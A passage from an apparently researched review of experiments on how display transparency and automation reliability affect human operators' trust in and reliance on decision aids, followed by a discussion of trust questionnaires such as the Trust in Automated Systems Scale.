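| Reliability | F(1, 59) = 36.62 | below .001 | .383 |
| Transparency | F(2, 118) = 0.54 | .586 | .009 |
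| Interaction | F(2, 118) = 2.24 | .112 | .036 |

F is the ratio of the variation associated with an effect to the unexplained variation, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the effect did not exist. Reliability had a very large effect on trust, and transparency had almost none. The predicted interaction was not statistically significant, but a sample this size could easily miss a small one.

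The gap in trust between the two aids grew over the session. Lehman concludes that people may begin with similar trust in a good aid and a poor one, then come to trust the good one more as they use it. This pattern is slightly odd, because the students had already heard how reliable their aid was. But just before hearing this, they had all practised with an aid that was right only 60% of the time, which may have made "90%" hard to believe.

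Lehman also looked at single ratings from late in the session, when trust should have settled. Because the two groups saw the displays in different orders, the analysis used the last block in which both groups had a given display, which was block 7 for the fullest display, block 9 for the sparsest and block 11 for the middle one. In these blocks trust declined as transparency rose (p = .034 for a linear trend), and the decline did not differ significantly between the two aids. Lehman suggests that each error with the fullest display put more false information in front of the student.

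A simpler possibility is that trust rose between blocks 7 and 9 regardless of the display. With three displays, a straight-line trend compares only the two extremes, which here were rated after those two blocks. Trust was changing over the session, so such a rise would look exactly like an effect of the display.

Many students may not have read the explanations. One reported searching each quarter of the image for about three seconds, which left three seconds for the text and the joystick. When asked at the end to pick out a line of text that had never appeared, about a quarter of the students failed. Excluding students who failed this check or a similar one on reliability did not change which results were significant.

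Neither factor affected how often students delegated. Only 26 of the 61 ever delegated, and one who never did said that delegating "felt like giving up". Another refused because even a 10% failure rate could lead to deaths. Twenty-two students ran out of time on at least one image rather than delegate it. Trust was fairly strongly correlated with how often students agreed with the aid (r = .595, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but hardly at all with delegation (r = .143).

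Delegation is an unusual measure of dependence in this task because a student who delegated could not correct anything until the next block, while one who took the aid's advice could still reject its next recommendation. The coffee machine's operators never had to give up control in this way.

### Better decisions without a change in trust

Gegoff and colleagues used a slower task, with no second task alongside it. Each of their 193 participants, mostly students, completed 120 missions with the same display and level of reliability throughout. For each mission, they chose between two uninhabited vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, changed these figures. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B.

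The Recommender failed by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. The medium display and the fuller one both charted its final scores for each vehicle. The fuller one also marked the hazards the Recommender had counted and how much each had added or subtracted. Suppose a storm should have added 14 minutes to a journey but the Recommender added only 10. The medium display would show a total four minutes too low, while the fuller one would also show the 10 minutes added for the storm, which the participant could compare with the 14 on the map.

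Participants rated their trust once, at the end. Ratings averaged 2.30 out of 5 for the 65%-reliable aid and 3.14 for the 90%-reliable aid. The difference was similar with both displays, at 1.07 standard deviations with the medium display and 1.27 with the fuller one. Neither transparency nor its interaction with reliability had a significant effect on trust.

Transparency and reliability interacted in their effect on the hit rate. Participants scored a hit when they accepted a correct Plan A and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. They scored markedly fewer hits with the 65% reliable aid than with the 90% reliable aid when using the medium display, but reliability made no significant difference with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the disuse that low reliability causes.

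Gegoff and colleagues' hit rate measures more than disuse, because someone who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information also missed a hit. An unreliable aid creates more chances for that mistake, since its information can be wrong while its plan is still right. The hit rate therefore does not separate people who rejected good advice from those who accepted it for the wrong reason. The mix of missions does not explain the result, because the pattern was the same or stronger when they repeated the analysis on the 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability.

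The fuller display did not help people catch the rare errors of the more reliable aid. With that display, they correctly rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the 65%-reliable aid but only 65% of those from the 90%-reliable aid. With the medium display, the figure for the 90%-reliable aid was 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stop checking the details when an aid is usually right. The evidence for this drop in correct rejections is weaker, because the interaction was not significant. The 90%-reliable aid also gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, so each person's rejection rate is based on at most 12 cases.

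Participants could evidently think poorly of the Recommender and still use it well, because they could check its plan. The fuller display also made checking easier. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and participants rated their workload lower, but their trust was no higher. This suggests that trust does not mainly reflect how much trouble a machine causes.

### A history that everyone already had

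In both experiments, low reliability reduced trust whatever the display, at reliability levels close to those of the coffee machine. But participants could learn about the failures in ways other than the display, so neither experiment tests the idea that a sparse display hides a machine's failures. The findings are therefore weaker evidence against Kaltenbach and Dolgov's result than they first appear.

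Lehman told students that past performance had shown the aid to be right 60% or 90% of the time, and more than nine in ten could repeat the figure correctly when asked. After each decision, students also learned whether their answer was correct. Because there were only two possible answers and the aid's recommendation was on the screen, they could tell whether the aid had been right too. Lehman gave the figure partly to keep trust ratings from varying as much while each student worked out how good the aid was. That makes sense in a study of explanations, but masking requires that people not know how reliable the aid is, and these students had been told.

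Gegoff and colleagues gave participants no reliability figure, but they described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable", warning that errors might be relatively common, and the 90% aid as highly reliable but not perfect. After every mission, participants learned whether the Recommender had proposed the correct plan and whether its information had been accurate, so they did not have to infer failures from signs such as a drifting temperature.

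The masking model shows how much difference this makes. The interaction depends on how far the fuller display raises q, the fraction of failures that operators register:

Predicted interaction = (q with fuller display − q with sparse display) × true gap in reliability

The values of q below are invented, and the true gap is 30 points, as in the coffee experiment.

| What the fuller display adds | Feedback on every trial? | q, sparse display | q, fuller display | Predicted interaction |
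|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of past errors | No | 0.40 | 0.80 | 12 points |
| Record of past errors | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.5 points |
| Explanation of current advice | No | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3 points |
| Explanation of current advice | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 points |

In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, raising reliability by 25 points raised trust by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. At that rate, the interaction in the first row would be about 0.4 points on the same scale, and the one in the second row only 0.05. The coffee experiment was probably closest to the first row, though its operators got some feedback from the plant. Lehman's experiment and Gegoff and colleagues' both belong in the last row, where masking predicts no interaction.

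In Lehman's experiment and Gegoff and colleagues', trust differed sharply between the good aid and the poor one, so participants had evidently learned enough about each aid's record to tell them apart. Feedback may not guarantee such knowledge, since Strickland and colleagues' students learned slowly even with it.

The results rule out the broader claim that showing operators more information of any kind makes their trust depend more on reliability. They are also some evidence against the idea that operators forgive failures that are easy to correct. Lehman's students could overrule the aid with a single click, yet they rated the 60% aid more than two and a half points lower. The comparison with the coffee machine is imperfect because the students first had to search the image for the error, which takes far more effort than repeating a command.

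A better test could keep Lehman's task but replace the analyses with a log that marks which earlier recommendations were wrong. Half the students would get neither the reliability figure nor any feedback outside the log, and the other half would get both. If the coffee result came from masking, the log should lower trust in the 60% reliable aid much more among the students who got neither.

### Other experiments with visible errors

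Wang and colleagues also gave feedback on every trial. Their participants used seven facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A machine-learning model trained on a public dataset advised them. Wang and colleagues set the model's reliability by choosing which predictions to show, so that each participant saw 20 predictions at 60% reliability, 20 at 75% and 20 at 90%.

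Each participant used one of three displays. The first showed only the prediction. The second added charts for the two facts that most influenced the model, and the third also showed the model's confidence. After each decision, a screen showed whether the participant and the AI were right.

At 60% reliability, people followed the AI more often with either of the fuller displays than with the sparsest. At 75% and 90%, the display made no significant difference. The increase at 60% came entirely from correct predictions, so people rejected good advice less often without accepting bad advice more often. This resembles the hit-rate result in the vehicle task. It is nearly the opposite of what the coffee experiment would suggest, since showing people more in that experiment made them think worse of the unreliable machine.

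The two results may not conflict, because one is about use and the other is about trust. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7 after every prediction, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but their paper does not report the results. Even an interaction in those ratings would be weak evidence about masking, because every participant saw the AI's errors as they happened.

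The participants' only role in Wright and colleagues' experiment was to look out for targets while watching a simulated squad of soldiers and a small ground robot go through a training course. According to *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), an Army Research Laboratory news article about the work, the soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood events and did the wrong thing. Gegoff and colleagues give the robot's two levels of reliability as 67% and 100%.

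The less transparent robot still explained its actions, its reasons for them and the outcome it expected. The more transparent one also explained the logic underlying its decisions. Neither transparency nor reliability affected how well people detected targets, their workload or their situation awareness, but reliability did affect their trust in the robot and their opinion of it.

People who had seen the robot make one mistake kept rating its reliability lower even when it made no more, and their ratings recovered only slowly. They also remained less confident in their own assessments of its reliability for the rest of the trials. The robot's explanations did not prevent this.

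The two accounts differ on whether every participant saw both robots. The abstract describes a design in which the same people experienced every combination of transparency and reliability, while the Army Research Laboratory compares people who had seen an error with people who never had. If everyone did see both robots, bad impressions from the unreliable one could have carried over and lowered ratings of the reliable one, in which case the true effect of reliability would be larger than the measured one.

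Transparency raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. This fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, in which people trust parts of a machine to different degrees. It also suggests that a single overall trust rating could miss an effect of transparency limited to one stage of the machine's work.

The sparser display did nothing in particular to mask the robot's errors, because they took place in the scene itself. A participant could see the robot respond wrongly beside soldiers who responded correctly, whichever explanation was on her screen, though she might lose count of the errors.

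### Delayed or uncertain feedback

Eloy and colleagues studied 19 teams, each with two people and an agent. The teams tried to place resources on a map of Denver where they would prevent the most crime. The "AI" followed a script and placed 12 pins in each six-minute round. Participants could move its pins but not delete them. They saw scores for the team and the agent only when the round ended, and then rated their trust.

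When transparency was high, the agent gave a reason for each placement and a certainty of "high" or "medium". When transparency was low, the agent gave no reason and the display listed its certainty as "unknown". The more reliable agent had high certainty about nine of its 12 placements, while the less reliable one had high certainty about only three. The high-transparency display therefore included information about the agent's reliability that was missing from the low-transparency display.

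This experiment comes closer to testing masking than either of the two larger experiments above. If the labels helped people recognise the poor agent, reliability should have affected trust more when the labels were visible. But low transparency lowered trust by 0.30 points and low reliability by 0.31, with no significant interaction between them. Neither significantly affected how many of the agent's pins people left in place.

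The score screen weakens the test because all participants knew how the agent had done by the time they answered the questionnaire. The brain recordings hint at what they knew earlier. Eloy and colleagues made these recordings with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. Transparency was associated with changes in several of the 42 measurement channels, but reliability was associated with a change in only one. The researchers suggest that participants found reliability hard to judge before the scores appeared.

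That guess is reasonable but a weak basis for a conclusion. With 42 channels and the usual significance threshold, about two should show a difference by chance. People also took around 14 seconds longer to move the unreliable agent's pins, so they may have noticed during the round that something was wrong.

When the agent explained less, participants also trusted their human partner slightly less and rated the team's coordination and cohesion lower, effects that an experiment with one operator could easily miss. Eloy and colleagues think the missing explanations disrupted communication in the whole team. Some effects of transparency on trust may therefore have little to do with what people learn about the machine's accuracy.

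In Hussein and colleagues' swarm experiment, how much participants learned about errors may have depended on how often they checked the swarm's advice. Gegoff and colleagues report that participants accepted more advice without checking it, and more wrong advice, when the swarm was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. Higher reliability and greater transparency each increased trust, but the two did not interact on any measure.

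This result would count against masking if participants had no other way to learn the outcomes. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation without checking it doesn't know that it failed, and a fuller display should have helped participants notice such failures. But they trusted the 90% swarm more than the 70% one, so they were getting information about reliability from somewhere. With only 32 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate interaction.

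Hussein and colleagues found that people whose trust came from the swarm's reliability correctly rejected fewer wrong recommendations the more they trusted it, while those whose trust came from its transparency correctly rejected more. If two operators both rate their trust at 80 out of 100, one because the swarm has usually been right and the other because she can follow its reasoning, the second is more likely to notice when the reasoning goes wrong.

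Only the driving research found that transparency and reliability interacted in their effect on trust, and the interaction differed from the one in the coffee experiment. In the thesis's first experiment, 27 drivers used one assistant that gave information unprompted and another that gave it on request, and they generally preferred the first. Drivers had lower workload and better situation awareness when the assistant was reliable.

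The second experiment gave 53 people one of three amounts of information. Those with the middle amount reported higher "cognitive trust", which usually means trust based on a reasoned judgement of competence, but only when the assistant was reliable. *When more is less* reports the same design and finding with 48 people, probably from the same experiment, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

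In both the coffee machine and the car experiments, reliability seems to have affected trust more when people had more information. But the coffee machine's fuller display lowered trust in the unreliable machine, while the additional information in the car raised trust in the reliable assistant. Exposing hidden failures cannot explain that rise, because learning of failures should lower a driver's trust, and if the assistant makes none, trust should stay the same.

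The car result could still come from drivers understanding the machine's record better. People sometimes count a correct output as an error, and an explanation can show them that the machine was right. In the extended masking model, if the share of correct outputs that people misjudge falls by ten percentage points, the perceived reliability of a 95% reliable machine rises by 9.5 points and that of a 65% reliable machine by 6.5. The more reliable machine gains more because it has more correct outputs to misjudge. This does not explain why the benefit appeared with the middle amount of information in particular. Drivers may have had too little time to take in the largest amount.

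## Information that reveals an error and information that only explains advice

When an automated system makes a mistake, the extra information on its display can make the mistake easier or harder to notice. If slime covers the waterworks' cloudiness sensor, showing that sensor's reading makes the wrong dose look right to the night operator, but showing a reading from a second, clean sensor would give her a reason to reject it. Both displays are more transparent than one that shows only the dose, but only the second offers diagnostic transparency, meaning information that lets an operator tell that a particular output is wrong.

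### What each kind should do to trust

Let a be the chance that the information supports the machine's output when the output is right, and b the chance that it supports the output when the output is wrong. For a machine of reliability r:

Chance that a supported output is right = ra / [ra + (1 − r)b]

If a and b are equal, this chance is r, and the information doesn't help the operator tell good outputs from bad ones, even if it is detailed. If a is larger than b, she should be more confident when the information supports the output and less confident when it conflicts with the output. The table uses invented values of 90% for a and 30% for b.

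| | 70% reliable machine | 90% reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right when the information supports it | 88% | 96% |
| Output is right when the information conflicts with it | 25% | 56% |
| Correct decisions if she accepts everything | 70% | 90% |
| Correct decisions if she rejects every output that conflicts | 84% | 88% |

Always following the information when it conflicts with the machine's advice raises an operator's accuracy by 14 percentage points with the less reliable machine. With the 90% reliable machine, an operator who does this will make more mistakes than one who ignores the information, because the machine is still more likely to be right when the two conflict.

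Diagnostic information could change trust in two opposite ways. It could expose errors that an operator had been missing and so lower her trust, mainly in an unreliable machine, as the masking model predicts for a history display. But it also lets her catch errors before they do harm. If her trust reflects how well she can work with the machine and its display together, her trust should rise, mainly for the unreliable machine, and reliability would affect trust less. The second effect should outweigh the first when she learns of every error anyway, because the display then reveals little that she would have missed.

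Information that supports right and wrong outputs alike should logically change neither operators' trust nor their decisions. But if operators find it convincing, it will raise their trust in reliable and unreliable machines by similar amounts and lead them to accept more advice, both right and wrong.

### Snow forecasts with and without their data

Short's school-closure experiments compared the two kinds of information. Students had to close the school if at least six inches of snow would fall. Each student worked at one reliability level, either 70% or 90%, and saw ten forecasts as bare numbers and ten with raw data. Icons showed whether temperature, humidity and air pressure each pointed to heavier or lighter snow, and a map showed whether the wind would carry the storm to the school. Every forecast that counted as wrong was two inches off and on the wrong side of the six-inch limit.

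In the first experiment, with 208 students, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as might happen if the weather had been hard to predict. In the second, with 163 students, the data always matched the snow that later fell. Wrong forecasts therefore looked as if the forecasting program had miscalculated, so a student who understood the icons perfectly could in principle have spotted them.

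Students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after seeing each forecast, again after learning how much snow had fallen, and once more at the end of each set of ten. Short estimated the effects of reliability, the data and their interaction. The remarks about dependence show that the first two estimates are not averages, although Short calls them "main effects", which normally are. In the first experiment, the data's estimated effect on dependence was 0.03 and the interaction was −0.37. Short says that the data made no difference to dependence at 70% reliability and reduced it at 90%. That fits if 0.03 is the effect at 70% alone, since the effect at 90% is then 0.03 − 0.37, or −0.34. If 0.03 were an average, the two effects would be about 0.22 and −0.16, which doesn't match Short's description.

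The other estimates therefore also describe a baseline of 70% reliability and no data. Adding the interaction gives the remaining effects, in points on the six-point scale:

| Experiment and rating | Effect of data at 70% | Effect of data at 90% | Effect of reliability without data | Effect of reliability with data | p for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before decision | +0.39 | +0.56 | 0.01 | 0.18 | .003 |
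| First, after outcome | +0.33 | +0.40 | 0.19 | 0.26 | .25 |
| First, end of set | −0.09 | +0.14 | 0.35 | 0.58 | .14 |
| Second, before decision | +0.62 | +0.61 | 0.22 | 0.21 | .93 |
| Second, after outcome | +0.52 | +0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 | .79 |
| Second, end of set | +0.45 | +0.03 | 0.84 | 0.42 | .02 |

At the end of a set in the second experiment, data that could reveal errors had raised trust in the 70% forecasts by nearly half a point and left trust in the 90% forecasts almost unchanged. This halved the effect of reliability on trust, the opposite of the coffee result. One would expect this if students valued the data because it helped them cope with a poor forecaster. They got feedback after every decision, so they had little chance to lose track of the forecaster's failures.

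In the first experiment, trust before the decision more closely resembled the coffee result. Reliability barely affected ratings of forecasts shown without data and slightly affected ratings of forecasts shown with data. But the data raised trust at both levels of reliability, whereas the coffee machine's longer display lowered trust in the unreliable machine. Exposed errors cannot explain the pattern, because these data never revealed an error.

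The timing of the errors may explain part of it. All students saw the forecasts within a set in the same order. In the 90% set without data, the only wrong forecast came second, so students made eight of their ten pre-decision ratings after that error. In the 90% set with data, it came fifth, so they made only five ratings after it. At 70% reliability, students made seven ratings after the first error without data and six with data. The later error in the 90% set with data could have raised that forecaster's ratings. The second experiment seems to have used the same forecasts in the same order without producing this interaction, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

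### A difference that began in the bare forecasts

The end-of-set interactions were +0.23 in the first experiment and −0.42 in the second, a difference of 0.65. Dividing each interaction by its reported t statistic gives its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.23, which corresponds to a p of roughly .005, so chance would not easily produce a difference this large. This suggests, but does not establish, that data that reveal an error weaken the effect of reliability on trust, while data that only support the advice do not.

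Most of that difference, however, comes from the forecasts without data. These forecasts were apparently identical in the two experiments, yet raising reliability from 70% to 90% increased final trust in them by 0.35 points in the first and 0.84 in the second. For forecasts with data, the increases were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.42. The second experiment's interaction therefore comes more from an unusually large effect of reliability on trust in forecasts without data than from an unusually small effect on trust in forecasts with data.

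Students may have been comparing the two forecasters they used. A student who has just been warned of several errors may find a bare forecast of the same reliability worse than she otherwise would. Chance differences between the two groups of students could also explain the result, because Short did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. Giving each student only one kind of forecast would remove the comparison and show whether the interaction remains.

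### More trust and less dependence

In the second experiment, the data raised students' trust in the forecasts that were 70% reliable but made students less likely to follow them. Short estimates the effect on following as −0.53 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a student follows a forecast. Students followed about 82% of these forecasts overall, so the estimate implies a fall from roughly 86% without the data to 78% with the data. At 90% reliability, the fall was only about two percentage points.

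The two changes are compatible if students based their ratings of "trust" in a forecast on everything on the screen. A student who finds the icons informative may give a forecast a high trust rating and still close the school when the number favors keeping it open. Short similarly suggests that students trusted the cues more and the prediction less.

With the revealing data, accuracy did not change significantly at either level of reliability, although reading the icons perfectly would have brought it close to 100%. In the first experiment, accuracy fell when students had data, by 0.34 in log-odds at 70% reliability and 0.40 at 90%. The data seem to have lowered accuracy by making wrong forecasts more convincing, but the choice of forecasts could have caused the drop instead.

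Students were wary of forecasts near the six-inch limit. The distance between a forecast and the limit explained 31% of the variation in dependence in the first experiment, against 4% for reliability and data together. In the second experiment, students were especially reluctant to follow forecasts of exactly six inches. Whether this reluctance paid off depended on the set:

| Forecasts of exactly six inches | Without data | With data |
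|---|---|---|
| 70% reliable | One, which was wrong | Two, of which one was wrong |
| 90% reliable | Two, of which one was wrong | Two, both right |

If students overrode 40% of the six-inch forecasts, followed all the others and never looked at the data, their accuracy at 70% reliability would be 74% without data and 70% with data. At 90% reliability, it would be 90% without data and 82% with data. The data would seem to reduce accuracy even though nobody had used them. The sets also differed in their errors. At 70% reliability, the set without data had two misses and one false alarm, while the set with data had one miss and two false alarms. At 90%, the single error was a false alarm without data and a miss with data.

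This flaw may also have hidden a benefit in the second experiment. If the sets with data were harder, students whose accuracy held steady were probably getting some help from the icons. The difference in accuracy between the experiments is in the same direction but is not significant (p = .07).

The icons were also poor evidence of forecast errors. Short built the displays so that two signs of heavy snow stood for four to six inches and three stood for six to eight. If the forecast was for four inches and six fell, two signs would fit both amounts, so even an expert could not have been sure the forecast was wrong. Students did not know this rule and had only ten forecasts in which to work it out. Several said the data confused them.

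In the first experiment, 78% of the students still preferred the forecasts with data, and 55% thought those forecasts more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. In the second, the figures were 84% and 63%. The students estimated the overall error rate fairly well but overrated the forecasts that came with data.

### Errors that people could see but accepted

Better displays do not necessarily lead people to reject more bad advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students did a version of the vehicle-choosing task with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. The sparser display showed only the weight the Recommender gave each of a vehicle's capabilities. The fuller one also charted the Recommender's calculations, so students could find its mistakes by comparing the chart with the map.

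With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice about 91% of the time, up from 86%, but rejected wrong advice only 73% of the time, up from 72%. Their trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5, and correct decisions took about a second less. Students became better overall at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree with it. They seem to have used the chart more to confirm that a recommendation was sound than to look for faults in it.

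Patton and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), where people used an aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but had no effect on how often people accepted the aid's wrong recommendations (71%).

With the fuller display in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, low reliability likewise no longer reduced operators' acceptance of correct advice, but operators were no better overall at rejecting wrong advice. This helps when an aid is unreliable, because operators who know that an aid is often wrong tend to reject some of its good advice. But it doesn't protect them from the errors that made the aid unreliable.

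One explanation is that a recommendation discourages people from checking the information beside it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by showing 142 students the same extra information with and without a recommended vehicle. Those who had extra information also judged after each mission whether it had been accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them, a statistically significant but very small difference. Having to make these judgements throughout may have led students to check more carefully than they otherwise would.

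Trust rose with the amount of information even when there was no advice to explain. It averaged 2.14 out of 5 when students saw only the system's final scores and 2.57 when they also saw the calculations. Students who saw the calculations were no better at judging whether the information was accurate, but they made correct decisions about four seconds faster and found the work less demanding. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the easier work to the simple graphical symbols in the fuller display. Ease of use may also account for some of the extra trust, in which case a clear display could raise trust in an unreliable system about as much as in a reliable one.

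Pooled results are consistent with a smaller benefit when the automation fails. Short summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, with effect sizes that are presumably in standard deviations:

| Effect of transparency on | Routine work | When automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors by the person using the automation | −1.02 | −0.44 |

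Transparency reduced errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, but the reduction was less than half as large when it failed, even though trust and dependence rose more. The rise in dependence is worrying if it meant that operators accepted the failed output, but harmless or even useful if it meant that they used the parts of the system that still worked. The meta-analysis also averages across very different kinds of transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, so it cannot show what effect information that reveals errors would have by itself.

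### Confidence ratings as warnings

A machine's confidence rating is diagnostic if it is lower when the machine is wrong. An operator who sees a low rating can then tell that the output may be wrong, but not what the mistake is.

About half of the students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60%. Students noticed the labels. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of the correct advice when it was somewhat confident, 87% instead of 91%. Their ability to tell right from wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two labels. They were also no more accurate than students who saw no labels, and reported no more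 trust.

This makes sense because even advice labeled "somewhat confident" was more likely to be right than wrong, so the label alone was never a good reason to reject it. The label could help only if it prompted a closer look that found the mistake. The fuller display should have made mistakes easier to find, but it did not make the labels more useful.

Pharmer and colleagues got a similar result in their second experiment with the ship aid, in which half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

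| Difficulty of the problem | Displayed confidence | Share of advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% |

The ratings had no statistically significant effect on trust or compliance. Trust averaged 7.24 out of 10 with the ratings and 8.10 without them. When the aid was wrong, students who saw the ratings followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't see them. There were too few students to rule out fairly large effects in either direction.

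The ratings also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. Displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the advice ranged from 59% to 100% correct. A student who took the ratings literally would have had little reason to treat easy and hard problems differently. But students in both groups followed less of the advice on hard problems, so they may have judged when to doubt it more from the ships' positions than from the ratings.

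Warnings can be more useful when they identify errors accurately. In a study by Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, 130 people recruited online checked a program that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In each round, the program mislabelled five of the 15 pictures and marked all five with a yellow border to show low confidence. The mislabelled pictures were cats and dogs for some people, and for others were animals the program had not learned to recognise, such as squirrels.

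The second group rated the program's process as clearer, perhaps because an error on a squirrel is easy to understand. They did not rate its performance higher or report being more willing to rely on it. Both groups had the same warnings, so the comparison tests the effect of the type of error, not of the warnings. On the value of warnings, Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better and faster decisions, and rated a program's performance higher, when its confidence ratings were accurate than when it always showed high confidence. In other work they cite, novices gave their lowest trust ratings to programs that performed badly while showing high confidence. Accurate warnings may therefore protect trust in an unreliable machine, though the evidence from the ship and vehicle tasks shows no such benefit.

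### Explaining errors before they happen

An operator may also forgive an error because she knows why such errors occur, even if she cannot tell which outputs are wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), by Dzindolet and others, reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with an automated aid. At first they thought the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

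Explaining why an aid sometimes errs can correct an unfair judgement, because someone who sees a good aid make an obvious mistake may otherwise think it unreliable. The same explanation could just as easily lead people to excuse a bad aid. If the night operator learns that floating leaves sometimes distort the cloudiness sensor's readings, she may blame leaves for every strange dose, including those caused by a broken pump. The explanation helps her identify the cause only if she can also see whether there are leaves in the water.

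The first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues suggests that telling people in advance how a machine works out its advice can help them accept good advice that looks wrong. Navigation rules generally required a right turn, but the aid sometimes recommended a left turn because it was safer. Students knew that the aid took the rules into account, and they followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study where the aid did not take the rules into account. They also followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

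Students in the newer experiment accepted more good advice and less bad advice, as a designer would want. But the studies differed in the aid's method as well as the explanation, so the recommendations themselves may have been easier to judge. Each student also received only four wrong recommendations, and nobody in the newer experiment used the same aid without the explanation.

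## Trust ratings, operator behaviour and sample size

Most of what these experiments report about trust comes from questionnaires, and they did not all use the same one. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, report that a 2021 review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 separate scales for trust in technology. Two experiments can therefore seem to disagree about trust only because their participants answered different questions.

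### What the coffee machine's operators rated

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the Trust in Automated Systems Scale from people's judgements of words, as they describe in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They had 120 people rate how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared the 30 most relevant words in pairs. The researchers then grouped the words that people found similar and wrote a statement for each of 12 groups. They published the scale in a journal in 2000.

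Operators rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, the operator is suspicious of it, she is wary of it, and its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven express trust: the operator is confident in the system, it provides security, it has integrity, it is dependable, it is reliable, she can trust it, and she is familiar with it.

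Several of these statements do not fit a coffee machine well. If the machine does not respond to an operator's commands, she has good reason to give it low ratings for reliability and dependability, and probably for confidence and trust as well. She has no obvious reason to think it underhanded or to feel less familiar with it. If those four ratings each fall by two points and the other eight stay the same, the average of the seven positive statements falls by 1.14 points, but the average of all twelve falls by only 0.67.

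The same reaction would lower the average score on Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust Scale even less. If only the ratings for its five reliability statements fell, by two points each, the average of all 25 would fall by 0.4. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, describes its emotional components as the strongest indicators of trust. These are presumably faith and personal attachment, which the coffee machine's operators had little time to develop.

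Other experiments used shorter scales. Participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* rated six statements, such as "I trust the Recommender". The scale was apparently adapted from Merritt's, which covers trust in general along with the machine's ability and benevolence. That experiment found no interaction between transparency and reliability on trust, but it measured trust differently from the coffee experiment.

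### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. When people related a word strongly to trust, they almost always related it negatively to distrust, with a correlation of about −.95.

But this correlation is between ratings of words, so it mainly shows that people understand the two terms as opposites. It does not show that someone who trusts a particular machine cannot also distrust it. The night operator at the waterworks may be confident in her doser and still be wary of it whenever the river floods. Jian and colleagues did not test the finished statements on people using a machine, but they recommended doing so to see whether ratings and use both fell as a system got worse.

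Later researchers tested the statements with factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to rate alike. Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, found two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They also found a trust group and a distrust group, and a single dimension fitted their data poorly.

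McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements when people rated AI systems, such as a self-driving car, from written descriptions. The statement about being wary belonged about equally to both. They warn that the split may come from the wording of the statements rather than from two different attitudes. For example, people who tend to agree with whatever they read will rate a system as both dependable and deceptive, which makes trust and distrust look less opposed than they are.

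Researchers find trust and distrust closely related even when they measure them separately. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, a 2026 study of a questionnaire with a score for each, reports a correlation of −0.79 between the two scores. Each score therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other, so some people could still feel both trust and distrust.

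Spain and colleagues' results were already nine years old, so Kaltenbach and Dolgov had a precedent for analysing the positive statements separately. There is also some evidence that the positive statements are the most informative. When McGrath and colleagues shortened the scale to three statements, they chose those on confidence, reliability and trust, all from the positive half. Ratings on these three distinguished good systems from poor ones and predicted people's intentions to use them about as well as ratings on all twelve.

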